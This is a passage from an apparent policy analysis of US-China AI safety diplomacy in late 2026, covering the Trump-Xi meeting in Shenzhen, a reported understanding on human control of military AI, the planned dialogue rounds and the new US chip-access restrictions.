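Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, cites a Chinese statement that both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI, but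 reports no major breakthrough.

The most specific result is one that Bessent described to the broadcaster CNBC: he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

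As Bessent describes it, the understanding is much broader than the nuclear agreement of 2024. It is also easy to satisfy without achieving much, since an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is still involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Better methods for testing how officers use such advice would help with this, and sharing them would reveal little about how to build a stronger model.

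It is unconfirmed whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported on 21 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th and were working out the agenda and participants. Three days later, Caixin still described it as set for November.

### Promised and passed on

The public record up to late November contains several promises and no known transfer of a safety method from one government to the other.

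| Subject | What the governments have said | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | They will discuss the risks and benefits of AI | A round in September, and another planned for 27 November |
| Incident channel | Each will warn the other of serious incidents | No public details of its staff or procedures by 17 November |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Still an expectation on 10 November |
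| Human control of military AI | The presidents agree on it, by Bessent's account | No written text and no explained method of checking |

Governments may have exchanged more in private, which would be natural for a security matter. But public channels have clearly carried much more technical content. Even without the Super Intelligence Dialogue, Chinese engineers can already read the testing network's guide to elicitation, download Inspect and study the investigators' report on the Hugging Face agents.

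Trump's position leaves room for some sharing, though not much enthusiasm for it. The Straits Times reports that in September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also that "we have to watch it". He objects mainly to rules that could slow American companies. Giving China a guide to testing wouldn't bind those companies, so he could agree to it while still refusing to give up the lead, as long as the guide did little for Chinese capabilities.

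Bessent's remark in May makes an American lead a condition for talking at all. That makes more sense as a point about bargaining than about safety. A government that is ahead can discuss safety without worrying that every concession will lose it the race, and it has more to teach. But if the United States talks because it is ahead, it will have less reason to talk as China catches up, even though a more capable China could do more damage with an unsafe system.

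American policy in mid-November broadly resembled the proposal. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which TechRadar says were aimed at Chinese organisations renting computing power in overseas data centres. The United States was thus withholding capabilities in the same month that Bessent offered to exchange testing practices. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restrictions. The timing is unlikely to have reassured officials in Beijing who already suspect that safety is a pretext for holding China back.

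Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A written definition of an AI incident and a named office on each side to receive alerts would be a modest result for a presidential meeting, but more than the two governments have published so far.
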